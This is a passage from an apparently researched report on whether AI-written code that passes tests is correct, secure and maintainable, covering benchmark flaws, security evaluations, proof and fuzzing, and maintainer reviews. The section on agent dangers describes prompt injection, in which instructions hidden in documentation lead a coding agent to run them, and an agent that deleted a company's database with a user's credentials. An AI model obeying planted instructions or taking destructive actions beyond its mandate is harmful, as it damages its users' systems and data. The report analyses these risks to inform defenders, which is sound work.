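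Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu needed a comparison. They had Claude loosen tests in tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests had let wrong code through. Some of the 61% are probably wrong too. If all of the 61% counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

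The median gain would be 45 tasks, or 9 points, compared with the average loss of 14.6 points in SWE-ABS. One shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because the 9 points are a maximum and the two teams took their patches from the leaderboard at different times. But an agent's resolve rate clearly can include wrong patches and leave out correct ones at the same time. This doesn't weaken Marcus's point about code that passes, since wrong patches still pass, but critics can't count every failed task as bad code.

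OpenAI had already announced by then that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) gave two reasons, one of which was faulty tasks. Engineers had examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the description.

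The other reason was contamination. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the fixes can end up in a model's training data. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some fixes from memory, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added it around version 4.1. A model that has memorized the expected name can pass an unfair test that a good programmer would fail, so passing these tasks is weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

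OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken too. Overly strict tests were among the main faults, but the engineers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which they named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

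### Whether stronger checks solve the problem

SWE-ABS spent about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened. This partly supports one reply to Marcus, that programmers should simply test more because AI has made both code and tests cheap. But GPT-5 had the human fix to compare against, and a programmer who asks for a new feature has no finished version to use that way.

Agents do much worse without one. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on tens of thousands of patches that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% of the incorrect patches and accepted 66.8% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests judged every patch correctly in only 9.2% of the tasks,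 the best result of any agent. This standard is severe, because each task had about 130 patches on average and Lu and colleagues had removed the easiest tasks. The main results don't include any of OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

Some of the disagreements arise because the issues leave details unspecified. In a task for the web server Caddy, users wanted one setting to accept several network addresses. The issue didn't specify whether the order of the addresses mattered or whether an empty setting should cause an error. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order, which the official tests check, and expected an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't expect.

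Property-based testing avoids relying on a few hand-picked inputs. A programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. For leap years, one suitable rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 of them. The one-line function counts 100 and fails at once, but writing that rule requires knowing the number 97. A programmer who knew less might state that two leap years never come in a row, and the faulty function would pass however many years the tool tried.

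A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. It needs no list of right answers, because a crash is nearly always a fault. But it would miss the bug in the leap-year function, which returns wrong answers without crashing. Setting up a fuzzer used to take expert effort, but an agent can now do most of it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes how a Claude agent set up 16 fuzzers and ran a compression program about 105 million times in 19 hours.

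A machine-checked proof goes furthest, because it covers every input. The programmer writes the property as a theorem, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called a kernel checks each step. For leap years, the theorem could be that for every year *y*:

is_leap(*y*) is true ⇔ 4 divides *y*, and either 100 does not divide *y* or 400 does.

Nobody can prove that the one-line leap-year function is correct for every year, because it is wrong about 1900. But suppose the programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and writes the theorem as "is_leap(*y*) is true ⇔ 4 divides *y*". The proof is then trivial and the kernel accepts it, but the function is still wrong about 1900. A proof guarantees that the program matches its specification, the precise statement of what it should do, but not that the specification is what people need.

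Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for nearly all software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. He expects AI to make such proofs mainstream, and by February 2026 there was some evidence for that. De Moura reports that Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and then proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original.

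The theorem strongly guarantees one property. A useless compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The rewritten library had also passed zlib's existing tests. De Moura regards testing and proof as complementary, because tests catch bugs quickly and with little effort, while a proof gives a guarantee.

The program that kirancodes fuzzed was this same library, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the Claude agent would not know about the proofs. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code, probably in large part because the Lean language rules out many such errors by design. They found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The reader ran out of memory and crashed when given a 156-byte file labelled as holding several exabytes of data. The other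 bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean, since patched, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. De Moura's safeguard against such failures is to have independently written kernels check the same proof.

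Bugs of this kind are rare, and developers can fix them once for everybody. Specifications are the larger obstacle, because each program needs its own. De Moura expects writing them to become the core of an engineer's work. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that the two always produce the same results. This could largely answer Marcus's objection about correctness for compression formats, cryptography and calendars, where people have already agreed on exact rules. It would do little for maintainability, because the tangled discount function would be just as awkward to extend even if it were proved correct.

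Most business software has no such agreed rules. When a customer applies a €20 voucher to a €15 order, the shop could refund the remaining €5, keep it as credit or cancel it. An agent could prove that its code does any of these, but only after the shop's owner has thought of the case and chosen one.

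## How working code can be insecure

A program that is rarely wrong, like the leap-year function, may be good enough if users run into its mistakes only by chance. But an attacker searches for those mistakes and needs only one. Ordinary tests mostly cover what honest users would do.

### A query that an attacker can rewrite

Suppose the online shop lets customers look up their orders by typing an email address. The orders sit in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. This function builds the command by joining strings, or pieces of text:

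```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If Ana types `ana@example.com`, the database looks for orders with that address and returns hers. The function also returns an empty list for a customer with no orders, so it passes tests for both cases. Then somebody types `' OR '1'='1` where the address should go, and the database receives this:

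```sql
SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the attacker's text closes the address, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the command matches every order in the shop, and the attacker gets them all. Programmers call this SQL injection. An ordinary test could reveal the flaw by accident, because a customer with the address `o'brien@example.com` would make the function crash, but few people would think of that test unless they already knew about injection.

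The safe form leaves a placeholder in the command and sends the address separately:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The database now treats whatever the customer typed as a value to compare, so the attacker's text counts as an address with no orders. Both versions pass the tests for Ana and for the customer without orders.

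Even the safe version shows Ana's orders to anyone who types her address. A reviewer can spot the joined strings by reading one line, but nothing in the function indicates that only Ana should see her orders. That is a rule about the shop, so somebody has to think of it.

### Functional and security tests on the same code

The first well-known measurement of insecure AI code dates from 2021. NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans* reports that about 40% of the code GitHub's Copilot wrote for tasks where security was crucial had security flaws. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the research, said this was because Copilot's training taught it to continue a text, not to write good code. Marcus later gave much the same explanation. But the researchers did not test whether the code worked, so the 40% doesn't show how often *working* code is insecure.

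Later benchmarks test the same program for both correctness and security. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks. In each task, a model writes the server side of one of 28 web applications in one of 14 programming frameworks. The graders check that the program works and then attack it with real exploits, including SQL injection. According to Kadam, the exploits succeeded on around half of the working programs.

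That share depends heavily on how thoroughly the programs are attacked. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same 28 applications. These exposed flaws in more than twice as many of the working programs as the original attacks, and a manual audit of all 71 new attacks found only one unsound. A program that survives a benchmark's attacks may therefore still be insecure. Von Arx and colleagues also used their method to create AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new applications.

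Two other benchmarks have the agent work in existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 features from open-source Python projects. In each case, a programmer had written the feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature, described what it should do, and had an agent write it again. They then ran the project's functional tests and the tests for the old flaw.

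*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same idea to 150 real flaws in seven languages. Each flaw has three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of the 450 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol close behind.

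| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that failed a security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% | 57% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

This is the most direct evidence for Marcus's sentence, since the same code passes one set of hidden tests and fails the other. Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues deliberately chose places where people had already made a security mistake, and most code is less dangerous to get wrong, so their results don't imply that three quarters of all AI code is insecure. The choice also rules out a fair comparison with people, because the original human version of every SusVibes feature failed its security tests. An agent that passes 11.8% of them has done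 better than those programmers did at first.

One security flaw described in SusVibes would be hard for an ordinary user to notice. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password-checking function for Django that returned "no" immediately if an account had no usable password. For a username that didn't exist, Django did a slow dummy calculation before refusing. Both answers were correct, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to tell which usernames were real.

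### Whether newer models close the gap

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, reruns the SusVibes tasks as new models appear. Its figures are weaker evidence than the academic ones because it profits from worry about insecure code, but they cover more recent models, and Endor tells the agents to follow security best practices. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor scored 84.9% for working code in March 2026 and 11.2% for code that was also secure. A month later, GPT-5.5 in the same editor matched the score for working code and scored 24.0% for code that was also secure. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 87.2% and 37.4% on the same two measures, according to Compagna (2026) in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

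Security therefore more than tripled in six months while the share of working code hardly changed, although changes in Endor's scoring may explain some of the increase. These figures exclude solutions that Endor judged the model to have copied or remembered from the published fix, which greatly lowers some models' scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 32.4%, but would have scored 46.4% with those solutions included. More capable models also wrote more secure code in Kadam's October 2026 tests. Even so, frontier agents produced working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

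How often agents write code that is both working and secure depends heavily on the type of flaw. Across Wu and colleagues' six agents, 34.3% of attempts met both standards when the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. The figure was 2.4% when an attacker could trick the server into fetching an address the attacker chose, and 0.7% when the danger was exposing private data. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a careful programmer adds a length check anyway, while deciding who may see what requires thinking about how people will use the program. In the shop, agents would more often fix the joined strings than notice that strangers can read Ana's orders.

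One objection to the lowest scores is that when a task description doesn't state who may see the data, the agent has to guess, and Wu and colleagues had switched off the tools it could use to ask. A good engineer would ask or choose the stricter rule. Sometimes the answer is in the surrounding code. Compagna describes a task in Home Assistant, a home automation program, where the original code let anyone on the network read the error log. Fable 5.1 inferred from the project's files that this way of serving a page skipped the login check, and put the log behind a login. No other agent on Endor's leaderboard had solved that task.

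### Asking for secure code

When Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with a one-sentence reminder to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The share of code that worked, secure or not, hardly changed. Much of the shortfall therefore came from models that could write safer code but didn't by default. Even with the reminder, more than half of the tasks still failed, and it did little to protect private data.

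Zhao and colleagues had less success with Claude 4 Sonnet, but their ordinary prompt already contained a general reminder. When they told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the share of code that was both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell slightly. When the agent had to list the likely flaws before starting, the share that worked fell by 7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

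The security of an agent's code can depend more on the existing code than on the request. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error. They removed the code and had agents rewrite it in two copies of the project. In one copy, similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the safe copy and 42% in the unsafe one. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points.

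When Sun and colleagues asked agents why they had written the flawed code, about three quarters of the answers cited similar code elsewhere in the project. Following a project's conventions is normally good for maintainability, and Dong and colleagues' training method rewarded it, but here it meant copying the flaw. A general security reminder narrowed but did not close the gap. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% in the safe copy and 68% in the unsafe one.

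When asked whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of its final messages and GPT-6 Astra in none. Routinely asking agents to check their code would probably catch many such flaws, but Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so they did not measure how often agents report flaws in sound code.

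Other safeguards don't depend on the agent. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, ran 33 exploit tests on web applications that the two agents had built, and concluded that the results depended mostly on the web framework. The experiment covered only 12 sessions, but the conclusion is plausible because a framework that sends database values separately from the query by default prevents most SQL injection, whoever writes the code.

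### When the agent itself is the danger

In August 2025, Marcus wrote *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* with Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher at the consultancy Kudelski Security. Most of the essay is about prompt injection, a separate risk from insecure code itself. An attacker can hide instructions in something a coding agent will read, such as a project's documentation, and the agent may carry them out on its user's computer. In the worst case, the attacker gains complete control of the computer.

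Marcus and Hamiel rely on demonstrations by security researchers. In one, Hamiel and a colleague broke into CodeRabbit, a popular AI code-review tool, and could have changed more than a million code repositories. CodeRabbit has since fixed the vulnerability. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often attacks happen. Marcus and Hamiel advise giving agents less access and less freedom to act without asking, or preferably not using them at all.

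An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In April 2026, an agent acting with a user's credentials deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. Marcus and Hamiel had already mentioned vibe coders who lost databases this way, and they blamed the unreliability of language models.

These dangers need different remedies, though people often confuse them. Reviewing the order lookup before release would catch the SQL injection, but it wouldn't stop an agent with the database password from deleting every order. Taking away the password would prevent that, though the injection would remain. The benchmarks of working and secure code measure only flaws in the code an agent writes, so PocketOS's loss is not evidence for Marcus's claim about code that passes its tests.

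It is closer to his special warning about OpenClaw, which runs on its user's own computer and can read messages, browse the web and run commands through whatever accounts the user connects. Marcus did not explain why he warned OpenClaw's devotees so much more strongly, but the essay suggests it is because an agent with more access can do more damage by mistake and gives an attacker more to gain.

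### Finding flaws and creating them

AI also helps defenders. Ong and Vikati point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in decades-old code. The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found.

Agents are less consistent at repairing flaws. In *CWE-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, and three other models, including GPT-6 Astra, came within three points. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks that required identifying and repairing flaws, and no agent fully succeeded on more than 30% of them. Many of the repairs were partly right, with average scores as high as 76 out of 100. *SecProbe*'s published results cover somewhat older models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two benchmarks' success rates can't be fairly compared.

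No published study seems to measure whether defenders find and fix flaws as fast as AI agents and people create them. Such a study would have to follow the same software over time and count both new flaws and the fixes that reach users. Benchmarks measure neither, and counts of security warnings in public repositories mainly cover flaws that tools can recognise.

The answer may differ between kinds of software. People and AI systems search widely used projects for flaws, but a small shop's vibe-coded order page may go unexamined until an attacker tries it. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that flaws left in a project lead to more flaws, and repairs to more secure code, because agents copy the examples they find there. In their experiments with web applications, secure code nearby raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by an average of 4.4 percentage points,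 while insecure code lowered it by an average of 3.4.

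## What project maintainers reject in code that passes

Few tests can show that a function is in the wrong file or that the next programmer will misread it. Open-source projects leave these judgments to their maintainers, who have to maintain the code they merge. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an experiment in which maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

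### METR's experiment

METR recruited four active maintainers from projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing framework). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main results cover the 265 of these that had passed the hidden tests.

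The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR told them that humans had written some of the patches, but not who or what had written each one. It asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. Each maintainer saw several models' patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they went along.

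Among the AI patches were 47 human ones, the fixes that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how far reviewers disagree about acceptable code, and adjusted the models' results to match:

adjusted score = share of issues where the maintainers accepted the model's patch ÷ 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore scores 50%, and one whose patches they accepted as often as the human patches would score 100%. Suppose a model passes the hidden tests on 60% of the issues and the maintainers accept its patches on 24%. The adjustment reduces the gap between the two rates from 36 points to about 25, because 24 ÷ 0.68 is about 35.

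The real figures were close to these. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Minor details alone don't seem to explain the models' low scores with maintainers. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to something they would merge. Human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected human fixes presumably needed only a little more work. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

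METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact figures, because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long.

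### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not properly fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's standards. The first two kinds of patch are incorrect, like the wrong patches that SWE-ABS found with tougher tests. Only poor code quality is relevant to the "maintainable, well-architected" part of Marcus's sentence, so METR's result doesn't mean that half of all *correct* AI code is badly designed.

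The main reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 30 patches that passed the tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51. Maintainers found more of the newer model's patches acceptable, but they also found more that passed without fixing the issue. Claude 4 Opus produced 60 passing patches, but the number that maintainers found acceptable barely rose. On many issues where the previous model would have failed the tests, maintainers now rejected the patch for code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on only three more issues than Claude 4 Opus and improved mostly in code quality.

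GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, almost as many as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 63, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Like Kadam's results, this counts against the idea that next-word prediction is the whole cause. But it fits Marcus's main claim well, because the two models would have looked about equally good from the test results alone.

The gap also varied by project: 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Pytest may have unusually high standards, or its reviewer may have been unusually strict. METR could not separate these explanations because pytest had only one reviewer.

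### What METR does not claim

The agents had one attempt and no feedback. The 47 human patches had been through review, where a contributor whose first draft duplicates an existing function usually hears about it and fixes it. METR therefore does not present the result as a fair contest between people and AI, or as evidence that the agents are fundamentally unable to do better. It expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

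The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, so the projects' usual automatic checks could not run, and METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. The maintainers may have recognised some human fixes, which were already in their projects, or guessed from the style that a patch came from an AI. Either would have favoured the human patches. Missing tests did not count against a patch, however, which favoured the agents.

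METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the hidden tests. It had checked this on a small sample, where the tests wrongly failed a valid patch for one issue in 27. Aggarwal and Hu's later results suggest that overly strict tests are more common than that, so the assumption may have lowered the models' scores by a few points. The assumption does not affect the finding about patches that passed.

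METR also found what it calls weak evidence that quality was improving more slowly than test scores. The models gained 9.6 points a year less with the maintainers than on the tests, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. Among only the models that led the field at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the models improved faster with the maintainers than on the tests. These results give little reason to think that the gap was widening.

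An earlier METR pilot, from August 2025, used larger tasks. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two mature open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four. The sample is tiny and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, but the pilot revealed missing tests and documentation, problems that mostly did not appear in the later study because its tasks were smaller and its rules looser.

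### Whether newer models close the gap

The newest model in METR's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable human review of its successors. Researchers have instead used automatic analysers to compare newer models, or had a language model apply written standards.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The newer models resolved 133 issues each, against 108 for Sonnet 4 and 79 for R1. The study then analysed patches only for the issues that both models in a pair had resolved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. It used CodeQL, which searches for known bad patterns, and CodeScene, which scores how healthy the code's structure is. Neither analyser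 found a statistically significant improvement in the newer models' patches.

This falls well short of showing that quality has stood still. CodeQL gave both Claude models the same result on 66 of the 71 issues. Even if the newer model had done better on all five others, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The analysis also leaves out the issues that only the newer models could solve, and it compares a model from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line with one from its larger Opus line. Kadam, who compared thirteen models on mostly small tasks, did find that more capable ones wrote more maintainable code.

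CodeQL's problem count is evidently a poor guide to what maintainers will accept. The count rose after 50.5% of the human fixes, all of which maintainers had merged, and after 5% to 15% of the AI patches. CodeScene's results for the human fixes, by contrast, were in the same range as those for the AI patches.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, comes closer to a maintainer's judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer listed criteria for judging a patch. Some are blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and others are desirable. The graders run hidden tests and check that the patch changes only what it should. They also run the agent's own tests on the old code,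 where they should fail. A language model then judges readability and design against the maintainer's instructions. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

One task, in a C++ project, asked for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds a prefix to warnings and prints them to the error output, and asked the agent to use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 kept handling longer warnings in this way, here simplified:

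```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only on a copy.\n";
```

The second line bypasses the new function, `LOG_WARNING`, and writes straight to `std::cerr`, the C++ error output. Today the user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of this warning will go to the file and the second will stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero even though it printed every warning correctly.

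In June 2026 Opus 4.8 led the benchmark with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The same two models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, so the drop reflects a harder benchmark. Because the benchmark changed, the rise in scores since June doesn't measure how much the models improved.

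At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker, because no patch can score above 100%. Probably more did, so the score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would reject 54.5% of the patches. Because the blockers include correctness, readers can't tell from the score how many patches worked and failed only on design.

There is also no human score to compare it with, and people might not do very well. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle flaws in the merged versions. Cognition sells coding agents, and it keeps the tasks private to stop models learning them, so outsiders will find the results hard to check. The scores in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent listing of the previous version, also come from Cognition.

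In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (November 2026), Lu, Zeng and colleagues found much less wrong with the quality of passing code. For their benchmark, they rebuilt 242 tasks from records of programmers working with agents on 61 public projects, and another 56 from a company's internal code. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, each in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands. A patch had to pass hidden tests and then a quality check by another language model. That model graded each patch three times, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity, design and fit with the project. A 0 meant a defect that should block a merge, and a 1 meant acceptable. To pass the check, a patch needed a median total of at least 3 out of 6, and no category could get 0 more than once.

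On the public projects, the quality check rejected only 2.1% of the attempts that passed the tests. Most attempts failed before reaching the quality check. The best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed both the tests and the quality check on 39.3% of its attempts.

The 2.1% isn't directly comparable with METR's half. It comes from newer models, and some of METR's rejections were for code that did not work. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a light model that may well accept code a maintainer would reject. The reference solutions also came from vibe coding sessions, and a project built that way may have few conventions for a patch to break.

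The internal tasks give some support to this last explanation. The researchers ran only GPT-5.6 Terra on them, and the quality check rejected 12.6% of its passing attempts, against about 2% for the same model on the public projects. They attribute the difference to the stricter structure and local conventions of a mature company code base. But that is only 13 of 103 attempts, and 10 of the 13 came from one harness, OpenCode. The company's engineers endorsed at least 97% of the quality criteria but did not check the judge's grades.

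In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models more broadly, on skills that matter for AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, models kept improving on tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding, but were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

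We would expect this pattern if training mainly rewards what a program can check. But designing an evaluation is very different from deciding where a function belongs, so these results are weak evidence about code quality. Given what Kadam found, newer models have probably narrowed the gap that METR reported in March, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What a merge decision measures

A maintainer's decision to accept or reject a patch depends on several judgements, including its correctness, its readability and its fit with the project's preferences. One project might accept a patch that another rejects for its naming or layout. A rejection rate therefore depends on both the model and the projects, and it would change if the same model worked on projects with less strict preferences.

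In real projects, people also reject patches for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents on GitHub. The unmerged requests tended to be larger and failed automatic checks more often, but social and organisational factors also played a part. For instance, a maintainer might turn down a sound patch because another contributor is already working on the problem. METR's reviewers had no such reasons, and had less to lose by accepting a bad patch, because nothing they accepted would go into the project.

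A maintainer who objects to a patch's design is predicting that it will cause trouble later. Experience makes that prediction valuable, but it is still far from certain. METR's four reviewers would have sent back about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged, and METR did not check whether those fixes had caused trouble since.

Automatic scores also measure maintainability only indirectly. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, has never been validated as a measure of maintainability. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of the field, found that studies typically infer maintainability from properties of the code rather than from the effort of maintaining it.

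In the C++ project, the maintainer's objection to the split warning depends on a guess that somebody will one day change where warnings go. That person would have to find every warning that bypasses the function, and the maintainer was trying to predict how long that would take. If nobody ever makes the change, Opus 4.8's version will have done the project no harm.

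## Whether AI-written code makes the next change harder

Researchers can test whether a maintainer was right to worry about a design by having somebody build on the code. A later change may also go badly because the task itself is hard, so they need a comparison. A fair one keeps the task, whoever attempts it, and the tests that grade it the same, and varies only who wrote the existing code.

Two studies published in 2026 tested whether code written by AI agents is harder to build on, and their results seem to conflict. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues) found that agents usually solve fewer tasks when they build on an agent's code than on a person's, even if both versions passed the same tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues) found a similar loss overall, but no loss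 where the agent's earlier code had passed its tests.

### Rebuilding a function, then changing it

Patel and colleagues' method, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two. Like SWE-bench, it starts from a project as it was just before a human fix. The researchers delete the bodies of certain functions, keeping only their names and inputs. A language model writes a detailed description of the missing code, and an agent writes the functions again. This produces two versions of the project, one with the original human functions and one with the agent's.

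The agent's version counts only if it passes all the "pass to pass" tests, which check existing behaviour, and still fails all the "fail to pass" tests for the coming fix. These checks ensure the agent has restored the old behaviour without solving the next task early. The agent then attempts the original issue twice, once in each version, and the benchmark's usual tests grade both attempts.

The 1,377 source tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual (several programming languages) and FeatBench (new features). The filter removed many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, between 186 and 233 of the 441 tasks remained, depending on the model. Across the four benchmarks, 406 tasks remained for all four models. For these tasks, the table gives the percentage each model resolved on human code, then on its own code.

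| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
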